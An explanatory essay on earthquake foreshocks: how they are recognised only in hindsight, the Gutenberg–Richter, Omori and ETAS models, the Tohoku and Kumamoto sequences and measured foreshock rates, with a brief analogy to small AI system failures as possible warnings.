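# Foreshocks known only in hindsight, and whether small AI failures can be read as warnings

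## What makes an earthquake a foreshock

A foreshock is an earthquake that comes shortly before a larger, related one in the same area. The larger earthquake is the mainshock, and the smaller ones after it are aftershocks. Seismologists can assign these names only when they know what other earthquakes are in the group. The United States Geological Survey (USGS), in *Foreshocks, aftershocks*, calls them "relative terms" and says nobody can identify a foreshock until a larger earthquake has struck in the same area. Seismologists still disagree about whether foreshocks also differ physically from other earthquakes in a way that instruments could detect before the mainshock.

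Magnitude is a single number that measures an earthquake's size at its source. Seismologists calculate it from the waves their instruments record. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means waves about ten times as large and roughly thirty times the energy. Agencies use several versions of the scale, and their figures for the same earthquake often differ by a tenth of a unit or more.

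An earthquake catalogue lists the time, place and magnitude of each earthquake a network has recorded. Instruments miss the weakest earthquakes, so a catalogue is complete only above some magnitude. The American national system adds hundreds of earthquakes a day to its catalogue, according to USGS's *Earthquake Sequence Product*, and most are too small or too remote for anyone to feel.

Earthquakes in a catalogue bunch together in space and time, and a group of related ones is called a cluster, or sequence. The mainshock is the largest earthquake in the cluster. Its aftershocks occur within one or two fault lengths of it and continue for days to years, until the local earthquake rate returns to its background level. A swarm is a cluster of small earthquakes that ends without a clearly larger one. Its biggest event often comes late, and seismologists think an additional process keeps it going,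 such as the movement of fluid or magma, or slow slip on a fault.

A swarm in progress can look just like a run of foreshocks. Scientific American's *The (Probably Not but Maybe) Shocking Truth about Foreshocks* gives the example of small earthquakes around Valparaíso, Chile, in April 2017. No one knew whether they were a swarm or foreshocks until a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck on 24 April.

### The Gutenberg–Richter and Omori laws

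Two regularities hold for earthquakes in bulk, and most of what anyone can say in advance rests on them. The Gutenberg–Richter law is about size. Each step up of one magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer:

N = 10^(a − bM)

Here N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in some region and period, a reflects how active the region is and how long the count runs, and b, the b-value, sets the ratio between the counts at one magnitude and the next. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) describes b as often close to 1, and at exactly 1 the ratio is ten. From 2015 to 2025, USGS counted about 1,600 earthquakes a year worldwide between magnitude 5 and 5.9, 110 between 6 and 6.9, 13 between 7 and 7.9, and 0.7 between 8 and 8.9. The ratios between neighbouring ranges are roughly 15, 8 and 19, so the rule of ten is approximate, and the last ratio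 is based on only a handful of very large earthquakes.

The Omori law is about time. The rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the mainshock:

n(t) = K / (t + c)^p

In this formula, n(t) is the number of aftershocks per day at time t after the mainshock, K is larger for larger mainshocks, c is a small constant that keeps the rate finite at the start, and p is usually near 1. There are about ten times as many aftershocks on the first day as on the tenth, according to the USGS guide to aftershock forecasts. The rate falls steeply at first and then very slowly. A slide in the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council's *Aftershock and Foreshock Probabilities* shows the aftershock rate of the 1891 Nobi earthquake in Japan over a hundred years.

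Aftershocks become less frequent with time, but their magnitudes do not get smaller, so a large one remains possible late in a sequence. The ETAS model (Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence), the standard statistical model of clustering, goes further and draws every new earthquake's magnitude from the Gutenberg–Richter distribution, whatever the size of the earthquake that triggered it. A triggered earthquake is nearly always smaller than the mainshock, because large earthquakes are rare, but occasionally it is larger and becomes the cluster's new mainshock. The timing is consistent with this. *What Are Aftershocks, Foreshocks and Earthquake Clusters?*, an archived USGS page, notes that the rate at which mainshocks follow foreshocks has the same pattern as the rate at which aftershocks follow mainshocks.

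### Tohoku, March 2011

In the spring of 2011, seismologists had to relabel a cluster of earthquakes off the Sanriku coast of northeastern Japan as foreshocks. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Seismic Activities Off-shore of Sanriku (Before the Main Shock)* records that a series of earthquakes began there on 13 February, the largest of magnitude 5.5. At 11:45 on 9 March, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck at almost the same place and caused a 0.6-metre tsunami at Ofunato.

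By 13:00 the Japan Meteorological Agency had put out a press release on the 11:45 earthquake, *平成23年3月9日11時45分頃の三陸沖の地震について* (2011). It listed four aftershocks strong enough for people to feel, the largest of magnitude 6.3, and asked the public to watch for the tsunami and for further shaking from aftershocks. It did not warn of a larger earthquake. The new earthquake was large but not unusual given the area's history. NIED's *2011年3月9日 三陸沖の地震* (2011), a web page published the same day by the institute that runs Japan's research seismographs, noted that a magnitude 7.0 earthquake had struck close by in 1981 and that earthquakes of about magnitude 5 were frequent there.

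Another earthquake, of magnitude 6.8, struck at 06:24 the next morning. The Japan Meteorological Agency judged it to be an aftershock of the 7.3 in *平成23年3月10日06時24分頃の三陸沖の地震について* (2011), published two hours later. The agency also gave hourly counts of the shocks that people had felt, and these look like an ordinary Omori decline. There were 13 felt aftershocks between 11:45 and 15:00 on 9 March (about four an hour), 11 in the next nine hours (a little over one an hour) and 6 in the eight hours after that (fewer than one an hour). IISEE, a Japanese seismological institute, uploaded a page on 10 March, *Off Sanriku Earthquake of March 9, 2011* (2011), that gives the details of the 7.3 under the heading "Mainshock".

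That heading was correct on the day. The 7.3 was the largest earthquake in its cluster, and the word means nothing more than that.

At 14:46 on 11 March, 51 hours after the 7.3, an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 (9.0 in the Japanese catalogue) began at the southwestern end of the active area. It became the mainshock, and the 7.3 became a foreshock. The 6.8 that the Japan Meteorological Agency had called an aftershock the day before also became a foreshock, as did the small earthquakes of February if the cluster is taken to start then. The labels changed because a larger earthquake had followed, while the seismograms of 9 March, the location and the direction of slip on the fault were the same as before.

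As at Tohoku, foreshocks at Kumamoto and Ridgecrest were recognized only after a larger earthquake followed. On 14 April 2016 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck Kumamoto in southwestern Japan. A day later the government's Earthquake Research Committee wrote in its *Evaluation of the 2016 Kumamoto Earthquake* (2016) that the activity "follows the pattern of main shock-aftershocks sequence" and that the aftershocks seemed to be declining. The evaluation used data up to 18:00 on 15 April. About seven hours after that, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck the same region. Under new Japanese guidelines issued in August 2016, the Japan Meteorological Agency stopped using the word "aftershock" in its disaster bulletins. At Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake was considered the mainshock until a magnitude 7.1 earthquake followed.

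The labels also depend on the cut-offs chosen for "nearby" and "soon after". For ten years the Japan Meteorological Agency described strong earthquakes in a rectangle of 600 by 350 kilometres as probable aftershocks of the 2011 earthquake. It stopped on 1 April 2021, as Jiji Press reported in *「余震」発表取りやめ 東日本大震災後10年で* (2021), because it could no longer clearly distinguish them from the magnitude 7 and 8 earthquakes that recur along the Japan Trench anyway. The old practice applied to a magnitude 7.3 earthquake off Fukushima in February 2021, but would not have applied if the earthquake had happened two months later.

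Researchers face the same choice when they sort a catalogue into independent earthquakes and clusters of related ones, which is called declustering. *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* (2026) argues that most existing methods may miss some foreshocks because they link earthquakes only forward in time, so the number of foreshocks in a catalogue depends partly on the method. A study of the Ridgecrest earthquakes, *Relationship Between the 2019 Ridgecrest, California, MW7.1 Earthquake and Its MW6.4 Foreshock*, calls foreshocks "an ambiguous concept without an accurate definition". That is a little strong, since the core of the definition (smaller, earlier, related) is clear enough and the ambiguity is in what counts as "related".

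### Three claims about foreshocks

It is easy to slide from "nobody could have called the 7.3 a foreshock" to "the 7.3 told nobody anything". There are three claims along the way:

- (a) Seismologists can apply the label "foreshock" only after the larger earthquake.
- (b) Nothing observable beforehand marks a foreshock out from other earthquakes.
- (c) A small earthquake is no evidence at all about what will follow it.

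Claim (a) is true by definition, claim (b) is empirical and could turn out to be wrong, and claim (c) is false.

A little notation helps to keep them apart. Let E mean that an earthquake has just happened, F that a larger one will strike nearby within a week, and X some measurable feature of the first earthquake or its surroundings. Then (b) amounts to

P(F | E, X) = P(F | E)

for every X, while (c) amounts to

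P(F | E) = P(F).

One equation compares earthquakes with each other, and the other compares the week after an earthquake with any other week. Claim (a) is about how a word is used and doesn't involve probability.

In the equation for (b), X must be something that ordinary clustering doesn't already take into account. Ordinary clustering includes the times, places and magnitudes of recent earthquakes and the usual rules for how they trigger others. USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock* points out that a cluster with more aftershocks than average is more likely to produce a larger earthquake, because it produces more earthquakes. Excluding such effects from X makes (b) the claim that nothing beyond ordinary clustering distinguishes foreshocks from other earthquakes.

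An earthquake can be called a foreshock only after the mainshock, but it might still be recognisable beforehand. Similarly, an illness is confirmed as fatal only when the patient dies, but doctors can often tell earlier that it will probably be fatal. If the slow slip that leads to a mainshock also produces foreshocks, they might move towards one point or differ in some other way from earthquakes that aren't followed by a larger one. Seismologists could then learn to spot the difference days before the mainshock.

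So far the data mostly favour (b). According to Scientific American, nobody could sort the separate seismograms of a sequence into foreshocks, mainshock and aftershocks if the dates and times were removed, though the article leaves open whether the instruments miss a difference or there is none to find. *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* cites four studies, from 2003 to 2011, which concluded that ordinary triggering explains many observed foreshock sequences. But Lippiello, Godano and de Arcangelis (2019), in *The Relevance of Foreshocks in Earthquake Triggering*, compared catalogues from four regions with the ETAS model and found significantly more foreshocks than the model predicts, an excess they could not attribute to gaps in the catalogues. If they are right, ordinary triggering does not explain all foreshocks. However, refuting (b) would require identifying a particular earthquake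 as a foreshock, and an excess in the totals does not yet make that possible.

The step from (b) to (c) fails for a different reason. A winning lottery ticket looks like every other ticket until the draw, and someone with a hundred tickets still has a better chance than someone with one. Earthquakes work in much the same way if ordinary triggering is all there is. Write λ(t) for the current rate of all earthquakes above some smallest magnitude m in an area. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, the rate of earthquakes of magnitude M or more is then

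λ(t) × 10^(−b(M − m)).

A small earthquake triggers others, which raises the overall earthquake rate, λ(t), before it decays along the Omori curve. The second factor, the proportion of earthquakes that reach a given magnitude, does not change. If the overall rate rises a hundredfold for a day, so does the rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes, without any of the small ones being special. The California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council presentation likewise states that foreshocks do not appear to be strongly predictive of the size of later earthquakes, but that clustering statistics predict changes in the earthquake rate by orders of magnitude. After a small earthquake, the chance of a larger one within a week rises from a very low base to a world average of about 5 percent, so most small earthquakes are not followed by a larger one.

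Japan now issues public advice on this basis. At 16:52 on 20 April 2026 an earthquake of magnitude 7.7 struck off Sanriku, and that evening the authorities issued a special advisory. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報について* (2026), the chance of a new large earthquake along the trenches off northern Japan was higher than in normal times, but still only about one in a hundred, based on past cases worldwide. The agency stressed that it was not announcing that one would come. AP (2026) gave the period as the next week or so. The advisory urged residents of 182 municipalities to be ready to evacuate at once, and the government lifted it after seven days, as reported in Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026). Officials did not have to decide whether the 7.7 earthquake was a foreshock, because the rule for issuing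 the advisory is based on a moment magnitude (the version of the scale based on slip on the fault) of at least 7.0 and a location close enough to affect the zone where a giant earthquake might start. Both were available within three hours.

The same three claims come up with small failures of AI systems. People can be certain that a small failure preceded a serious one only after the serious one has happened. Small failures that precede serious ones may still differ from other small failures in ways people could observe at the time. Even if they don't, small failures may raise the chance of a serious one, and it may be possible to say by how much.

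## How ordinary triggering produces foreshocks in the ETAS model

Much of the support for claim (b), that nothing observable beforehand distinguishes a foreshock, comes from the ETAS model, which has no separate rule for foreshocks. In the model, any earthquake can trigger others of any size, and a foreshock is an earthquake whose chain of triggered earthquakes happens to include a larger one. The cascade hypothesis is that real foreshocks arise this way. The rival preparatory hypothesis is that a process such as slow slip or fluid movement leads up to the mainshock and produces the foreshocks. *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* treats the two hypotheses as idealised extremes, since both processes may operate in one real sequence.

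### The rate equation

The model is a formula for the rate of earthquakes of magnitude m at place x and time t, given every earthquake up to then:

λ(t, x, m) = [ μ(x) + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ) h(x − xᵢ, mᵢ) ] × f(m)

The sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, where the i-th struck at time tᵢ and place xᵢ with magnitude mᵢ. The first term, μ(x), is the background rate of earthquakes that occur because plate motion slowly loads the faults, not because earlier earthquakes triggered them.

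Each earlier earthquake then adds a contribution of its own. Its overall size is the productivity, κ, which is the average number of earthquakes that one earthquake triggers directly:

κ(m) = K₀ × 10^(α(m − m₀))

Here m₀ is the smallest magnitude in the model, K₀ is the average number of earthquakes that an earthquake of that magnitude triggers, and α sets how quickly this number grows with magnitude. Large earthquakes trigger more because their ruptures disturb the stress over a larger area.

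The function g spreads those triggered earthquakes over time:

g(τ) = ((p − 1)/c) × (1 + τ/c)^(−p)

This is the Omori law, rescaled so that it adds up to one. It gives the probability of each delay τ between an earthquake and one that it triggers directly. The function h does the same for the distance r between them:

h(r, m) = ((q − 1)/(πD)) × (1 + r²/D)^(−q), where D = d × 10^(γ(m − m₀))

Most triggered earthquakes occur close to the one that triggered them, but a few occur far away. The term D spreads them over a wider area when the triggering earthquake is larger.

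The last factor is the Gutenberg–Richter law, written as a probability density:

f(m) = b ln(10) × 10^(−b(m − m₀))

The magnitude distribution stands outside the brackets in the ETAS formula, so it is the same for background and triggered earthquakes. As Zhuang and Sornette explain, it is also independent of the times, places and magnitudes of past earthquakes, which affect only how many more will come, when and where. This independence is an assumption, and *Magnitude Of Earthquakes Controls The Size Distribution Of Their Triggered Events* (2019) disputes it.

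The calculations below use the parameter values from the synthetic catalogues in *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* (m₀ = 3, b = 1.06, α = 0.8, K₀ = 0.038, c = 0.024 and p = 1.27) and assume that c is in days. They are illustrative and not a forecast for any region.

### The branching ratio

Averaging the productivity over all magnitudes gives the branching ratio, the number of earthquakes that an average earthquake triggers directly:

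n = K₀ × b/(b − α)

The formula holds only if α is smaller than b. Otherwise the rare giant earthquakes trigger so many others that the average is infinite. With the illustrative values, n is 0.038 × 1.06/0.26, or about 0.15. A hundred background earthquakes directly trigger about 15 others, those trigger two or three more, and the cascade soon dies out. The total is the background multiplied by 1 + n + n² + ... = 1/(1 − n), which is about 1.18 here. If n were 0.9, the long-run rate would be ten times the background.

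At n = 1 the sum is no longer finite. Holschneider (2025), in *The clock advance description of the Epidemic Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model*, describes how each generation is on average larger than the last when n is above 1. The gaps between earthquakes may then shrink so fast that the rate grows without limit within a finite time, although a cascade can still die out by chance. Real earthquake rates fall back to the background rate even after the largest mainshocks, so a long-run model of seismicity needs a branching ratio below 1.

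The branching ratio also depends on m₀, because lowering m₀ adds a great many tiny earthquakes that can trigger others. Holschneider points out that m₀ differs from the magnitude below which instruments miss earthquakes, and that it is essentially impossible to estimate from data. A branching ratio therefore means little without the value of m₀ used to calculate it.

### Simulating a small catalogue

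There are two ways to generate a catalogue from the rate equation. One is to go forward in time from each earthquake to the next, updating the rate after each. The other is to go by generations, first the background earthquakes, then the ones they trigger, and so on. Both give the same kind of catalogue, and the generations are easier to follow. Take a period of 1,000 days with 0.1 background earthquakes a day, the set-up in *Bayesian modelling of the temporal evolution of seismicity using the ETAS.inlabru R-package* (2022). The steps, much as *Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* (2021) lists them, are these:

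1. Draw the number of background earthquakes from a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of independent random events) with a mean of 100. Scatter them at random over the 1,000 days, and place them on the map in proportion to μ(x).
2. Give each one a magnitude. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and set m = 3 − log₁₀(u)/1.06. Half of the earthquakes come out below magnitude 3.3 and about nine in ten below magnitude 4.
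3. Work out κ(m) for each earthquake and draw the number it actually triggers from a Poisson distribution with that mean. For most of them the number is zero, because κ is only 0.07 at magnitude 3.3.
4. Give each triggered earthquake a delay from g, a distance from h, and a magnitude by exactly the same method as in step 2. Discard any that fall after day 1,000.
5. Treat the new earthquakes as parents and go back to step 3. Stop when a generation is empty.

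The finished catalogue has about 118 earthquakes on average, and about one of them is of magnitude 5 or more.

Suppose that one of the background earthquakes falls on day 212 and its magnitude draw is u = 0.02, which makes it a magnitude 4.6. Its productivity is 0.73, and the Poisson draw gives it one triggered earthquake. Let that earthquake arrive seven hours later, the median delay for direct triggering. If its magnitude draw is 0.6, it is a magnitude 3.2, and the 4.6 is a mainshock with one aftershock. If the draw is 0.01, it is a magnitude 4.9, and the 4.6 is a foreshock. Any draw below 0.02 makes the triggered earthquake larger than the first, so the chance that the 4.6 turns out to be a foreshock is one in fifty.

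The date, place and magnitude of the 4.6 are the same either way, and so is the number of earthquakes it triggers. A simulation can draw all the magnitudes first, as *Limits of Declustering Methods for Disentangling Exogenous from Endogenous Events* (2009) does for a synthetic catalogue, because none of them depends on the past. It has to draw the times one after another, since each depends on the times and magnitudes of earlier earthquakes.

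### How often an earthquake triggers a larger one

The same parameters give the chance that an earthquake directly triggers one at least as large as itself. A magnitude 5 earthquake triggers 0.038 × 10^1.6, or about 1.5, earthquakes above magnitude 3. Each of these has a 10^(−2.12), or about 0.8 percent, chance of reaching magnitude 5, so the product is about 1 percent.

A magnitude 6 earthquake triggers more than six times as many, about 9.5 on average. But only about 0.07 percent of them reach magnitude 6, so the chance of triggering one that large falls to about 0.6 percent.

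| First earthquake | Earthquakes above magnitude 3 it directly triggers | Chance that each is at least as large as the first | Chance of directly triggering one at least as large | Chance of directly triggering a magnitude 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 4 | 0.24 | 8.7% | 2.1% | 1 in 72,000 |
| Magnitude 5 | 1.5 | 0.76% | 1.1% | 1 in 11,000 |
| Magnitude 6 | 9.5 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 1 in 1,800 |
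| Magnitude 7 | 60 | 0.006% | 0.35% | 1 in 290 |

The chance that an earthquake triggers one at least as large falls with magnitude because α is smaller than b. An earthquake one magnitude unit larger triggers about 6.3 (10^0.8) times as many earthquakes, but each of these is about 11.5 (10^1.06) times less likely to match it in size. The chance is therefore multiplied by 0.55 for each added unit. If α and b were equal, the two effects would cancel, and earthquakes of every size would have the same chance of triggering one at least as large.

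Larger earthquakes are less likely to trigger an earthquake larger than themselves, but much more likely to trigger a magnitude 7 (last column), because they trigger more earthquakes of all sizes.

Including earthquakes triggered indirectly, through other triggered earthquakes, multiplies the expected number by 1/(1 − n), which raises the 1.1 percent for magnitude 5 to about 1.4 percent. That is still well below the observed world average of about 5 percent, but the direct chance is proportional to K₀, so parameters with more triggering would raise it.

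### Patterns that looked like warning signs

Foreshocks in real catalogues seemed to have properties that other earthquakes lacked. In the 1970s seismologists found that the average rate of earthquakes rises before a mainshock roughly in inverse proportion to the time remaining, a pattern called the inverse Omori law. Many studies also found a lower b-value among foreshocks, meaning a larger share of big earthquakes, and some found that foreshocks move towards where the mainshock will start. These patterns raised hopes of predicting mainshocks, and researchers proposed special physical mechanisms to explain them, such as slow weakening of the rock by corrosion.

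Helmstetter, Sornette and Grasso (2003) showed in *Mainshocks are Aftershocks of Conditional Foreshocks* that all three patterns follow from the ETAS model. Their argument depends on the fact that researchers collect foreshocks by first picking out the mainshocks and then looking at what came before them. In the model, earthquakes strike more often when the rate λ is high, so the times at which mainshocks strike are disproportionately times of high λ. The rate is high mainly because other earthquakes have recently struck nearby. A researcher looking back from those times will therefore find more earthquakes than usual, and more of them close to the mainshock than far from it.

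The paper compares this with a random walk that moves up one step when a fair coin lands heads and down one when it lands tails. If we generate many walks of 100 tosses and keep only those that end 20 steps above the start, this selection makes their average climb steadily, by a fifth of a step per toss, even though every toss was fair.

The mathematics gives the shape of the rise. Let 1 + θ be the exponent of the Omori law for direct triggering (the p of the rate equation). Triggered earthquakes trigger others in turn, which prolongs the sequence, so the total rate K(s) at a time s after an earthquake falls more slowly, as 1/s^(1−θ). Now take a mainshock at time t_c and an earlier time t. The rates at the two times are correlated because the same, still earlier earthquakes contribute to both. Adding up the product of the two contributions over all earlier times τ gives

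∫ K(t − τ) K(t_c − τ) dτ ∝ 1/(t_c − t)^(1−2θ).

The average rate before the mainshock therefore rises as an inverse power of the time remaining, with a smaller exponent than the aftershock decay. If θ is 0.2, the exponents are 0.6 before and 0.8 after. The average rate is then about 4 times higher one day before the mainshock than ten days before, and about 6 times higher one day after it than ten days after. These exponents apply fairly close to the mainshock and when α is less than half of b. For larger α, there was no complete derivation, but simulations gave larger exponents that drew closer together as α approached b.

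The rise appears in the average of many sequences but seldom in a single one. Helmstetter and colleagues plotted eleven simulated sequences before magnitude 5.5 mainshocks next to the average of 250. The average accelerates smoothly, while the individual sequences fluctuate with no visible acceleration. After the mainshock, every individual sequence clearly slows down, because a mainshock triggers enough earthquakes by itself for the Omori decay to be visible. Before the mainshock there may be only a few earthquakes or none. Someone watching one cluster in progress would not see the smooth curve, which appears only when many clusters are lined up by the times of their mainshocks and averaged.

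Selection also explains why big earthquakes make up a larger share of foreshocks. Asking schoolchildren how many children are in their family gives a higher average than asking parents, because large families send more children to school. Likewise, tracing triggered earthquakes back to their parents, the earthquakes that triggered them, leads disproportionately to large ones. With the illustrative parameters, earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more make up only 0.07 percent of those above magnitude 3, but they do 17 percent of the direct triggering. The parents' magnitudes follow a Gutenberg–Richter law with exponent b − α = 0.26 instead of b = 1.06.

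Not every earthquake before a mainshock is its ancestor, so the full distribution is a mixture:

P(m) = (1 − q) × (ordinary law with exponent b) + q × (law with exponent b − α)

The weight q grows as the mainshock approaches, so a seismologist who fits a single b-value to a small number of foreshocks will find that the b-value falls, even though the model draws every magnitude from the same distribution.

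Selecting mainshocks also distorts the magnitude distribution. *The Effect of Declustering on the Size Distribution of Mainshocks* (2020) reports on 2,000 synthetic ETAS catalogues, all with a single magnitude law. Whenever the analysis kept only the largest earthquake in each cluster, the b-value was lower than the one used in the simulation. In the real California catalogue, the b-value ranged from 0.73 to 1.00, depending on the declustering method. A difference in b-value between labelled groups is therefore weak evidence that the groups differ physically, since the labelling alone can produce it.

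Foreshocks migrate towards the mainshock because they belong to chains of triggered earthquakes. Each earthquake in a chain strikes some distance from the one that triggered it, so the chain wanders outwards as a random walk does. It also wanders outwards when traced back from the mainshock, which means that in forward time the foreshocks close in on the mainshock. Their typical distance from it shrinks as (t_c − t)^H, where H is θ divided by the exponent that governs how triggering falls off with distance. In a simulation where H should have been 0.2, the measured value was 0.18. With θ close to zero, the migration almost disappeared.

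### The comparison with Southern California

Helmstetter and Sornette (2003), in *Foreshocks Explained by Cascades of Triggered Seismicity*, tested these predictions on the Southern California catalogue for 1932 to 2000, which has more than 22,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more. They treated earthquakes of every size from magnitude 3 up as targets and averaged the seismicity before and after them. In their main analysis, they counted every earlier earthquake within 50 kilometres and a year of the target, even those larger than the target. Most of those would not be foreshocks in the usual sense, but including them avoids a magnitude constraint that would itself affect the results.

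The average earthquake rate rose before the targets and fell after them, in both cases roughly as a power of time. Both exponents were close to 1 and indistinguishable in the data, as expected from the model when α is about 0.8. At short distances, the rise began as much as ten years before the target, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all of it was the final stage of preparation for a particular earthquake.

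The clearest result is that the average earthquake rate before a target did not depend on the target's magnitude, whereas the number of aftershocks grew by a factor of about six per unit of magnitude. Magnitude 3 and magnitude 6 earthquakes had the same rise before them, with the same slope and height. Larger mainshocks did have somewhat more foreshocks in the strict sense, but synthetic ETAS catalogues show the same increase. The increase comes from the definition, which requires a foreshock to be smaller than its mainshock, so a magnitude 6 earthquake can be a foreshock of a magnitude 6.5 but not of a magnitude 5.

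Individual real sequences were as irregular as the simulated ones. The magnitude 7.3 Landers earthquake came 66 days after the magnitude 6.1 Joshua Tree earthquake. In between, the count of earthquakes rose in separate bursts rather than accelerating steadily. The paper attributes these bursts to successive rounds of triggering.

The catalogue agreed less well with the model on the other two patterns. The share of large earthquakes increased as the target approached, and the extra part looked like a second Gutenberg–Richter law, but its exponent was 0.6 ± 0.1, where the model gives 0.2 ± 0.2. Helmstetter and Sornette attribute the difference to small samples and the many earthquakes that instruments miss just after a large one. That is plausible, but the catalogue still confirmed only the form of the prediction, not the value of the exponent. The distance to the target also shrank with time,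 with an exponent of 0.3 ± 0.1, but Helmstetter and Sornette think this is probably an artefact. Background earthquakes scattered over the whole area dominate the count long before the target, and clustered ones dominate shortly before it, so the average distance would shrink even if the activity did not migrate toward the target.

Averaging can also mislead when two aftershocks of a large earthquake happen to fall close together. Neither may have triggered the other, but the earlier one is still counted as a foreshock of the later one. Enough such pairs would produce an apparent inverse Omori law. The paper argues that they are a minority because, for realistic parameters, an earthquake directly triggers only a negligible fraction of the activity that occurs more than a few days after it.

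Helmstetter and Sornette conclude that their results validate the hypothesis that foreshocks, mainshocks and aftershocks are physically indistinguishable. That goes further than the comparison allows. A match shows that the rise in rate and the excess of large earthquakes don't require a special process, but it doesn't rule one out. As *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* notes, models with a preparatory process can reproduce many of the same statistics. The comparison also covered only times, places and magnitudes. Helmstetter and Sornette accept that foreshocks might differ in some other respect, such as the shape of their seismic waves. They also discuss a 1996 study which found that some Californian foreshocks had not changed the stress on the fault in a way that would trigger the mainshock. They suggest that passing seismic waves, or a small earthquake missing from the catalogue,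 may have triggered it instead. Both suggestions are plausible, but the second is hard to test because it relies on earthquakes that nobody recorded.

### What the model implies about the size of the next earthquake

If the ETAS model were exactly true, no property of a foreshock could reveal the size of what comes next. For the next earthquake in the catalogue,

P(magnitude ≥ M | everything so far) = 10^(−b(M − m₀)),

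and the right-hand side contains nothing about the past. The magnitude 7.3 earthquake off Sanriku on 9 March 2011 is an example. Suppose someone had known that day that a larger earthquake would follow. With b equal to 1 and no upper limit on magnitude, the chance that it would be as large as 9.1 was still only 10^(−1.8), or about 1.6 percent, and no study of the 7.3 could have improved on that figure.

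Helmstetter and colleagues tested whether the rate of recent earthquakes could predict earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in synthetic catalogues. An alarm that came on when the last 100 earthquakes had occurred within a short enough time covered 0.16 percent of the time and caught 20 percent of the targets, more than a hundred times better than chance. An alarm based on a low b-value did much worse relative to chance, catching 29 percent of the targets while covering 11 percent of the time. The simulations had a branching ratio of 1, where clustering is extremely strong, and the gains would be smaller with less triggering. Even so, Helmstetter and colleagues have good reason to call foreshocks "genuine forerunners" of large earthquakes.

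These gains are compatible with the independence of magnitudes because the alarms detect bursts of earthquakes of all sizes. In the model, an alarm that catches 20 percent of magnitude 6 earthquakes also catches about 20 percent of magnitude 3 earthquakes, so large earthquakes are as predictable as small ones. The b-value works as an alarm only because a low value usually means that a large earthquake has struck recently and raised the rate of earthquakes. The b-value would therefore add no information for anyone who had already calculated λ from the full catalogue, as claim (b) requires.

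This result holds only if magnitudes are drawn independently. In the critical earthquake model, a large mainshock is the end of a build-up across a whole region, and larger mainshocks should have more foreshocks, spread over a wider area. Helmstetter, Hergarten and Sornette, in *Properties of Foreshocks and Aftershocks of the Non-Conservative SOC Olami-Feder-Christensen Model*, found a dependence of this kind in a simple mechanical model that, like ETAS, has no special rule for foreshocks. The model is a grid of blocks in which each block that slips passes part of its load to its neighbours. Its aftershock sequences are far too short and sparse to resemble California's, with one of the more active lasting the equivalent of an hour, so it is a poor guide to real faults. But it shows that foreshocks can arise from simple interactions and still carry information about the size of the mainshock.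 The ETAFS model, a variant of ETAS with an added preparatory phase, builds in such a link by making the number of extra foreshocks grow with the magnitude of the earthquake that ends the cluster.

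## How often a small earthquake is followed by a larger one

About half of large earthquakes had foreshocks, but only about one earthquake in twenty turns out to be a foreshock. The figures differ because the first is a share of large earthquakes and the second is a share of all earthquakes, most of which are small. Someone who has just felt a small earthquake needs to know how often a large one follows, which the first figure doesn't measure.

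The better-known figure is that half of large earthquakes have foreshocks. *Stanford study casts doubt on the predictive value of earthquake foreshocks* (Shwartz, 2018) quotes the seismologist William Ellsworth giving this figure for major earthquakes in general, and an older USGS page gives it for the biggest earthquakes in California. It doesn't mean that a small earthquake has a roughly even chance of leading to a large one, although it is easy to misread that way.

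A count shows how far off that is. With a b-value of 1, 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more include about 10 of magnitude 7 or more. Suppose that half of those 10 had one foreshock of magnitude 5 or more. Then 5 of the 990 smaller earthquakes were foreshocks to a magnitude 7, which is about 0.5 percent. In general, if no large earthquake has more than one foreshock,

P(a large one follows | small) = P(a small one came before | large) × (number of large / number of small).

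Here that is 0.5 × 10/990. Even if all ten large earthquakes had had a foreshock, the chance would have been only 1 percent.

The two figures differ even more when smaller foreshocks are included. The same region would have about 100,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more for the same ten of magnitude 7. More of the ten would have had a foreshock in that larger set, but if none had more than one, at most 1 in 10,000 of the smaller earthquakes would have been foreshocks.

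### Measured rates

Some studies start with large earthquakes and look back for foreshocks. *Foreshocks (1966-1980) in the San Andreas System, California* (Jones, 1984) examined 20 mainshocks of magnitude 5 or more. Seven of them, or 35 percent, had foreshocks within one day and 5 kilometres. None of the four mainshocks on reverse faults (where one side rides up over the other) had any. *Prediction probabilities from foreshocks* (Agnew and Jones, 1991) used a wider window of three days and 10 kilometres. It estimated that 50 percent of moderate Californian mainshocks had foreshocks no more than three magnitude units smaller, and assumed that this share rises in a straight line as smaller foreshocks are counted. If that line starts at zero for foreshocks as large as the mainshock, only a third of magnitude 7 earthquakes would have a foreshock of magnitude 5 or more, and the 0.5 percent above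 would fall to about 0.3 percent.

Other studies start with small earthquakes and count how many were followed by larger ones. Jones (1985), in *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California*, found that 6 ± 0.5 percent of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more were followed by a larger one within five days and 10 kilometres. This percentage did not vary significantly with the size of the first earthquake between magnitudes 3 and 5. However, the second earthquake could be only slightly larger than the first. The chance of a mainshock of magnitude 5 or more was below 1 percent after a magnitude 3 earthquake and 6.5 ± 2.5 percent after a magnitude 5.

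Reasenberg and Jones (1989), in *Earthquake hazard after a mainshock in California*, developed a model that gives the probability of both aftershocks and larger mainshocks. It combines the Omori and Gutenberg–Richter laws. After an earthquake of magnitude Mₘ, the daily rate of earthquakes of magnitude M or more is

rate = 10^(a + b(Mₘ − M)) × (t + c)^(−p),

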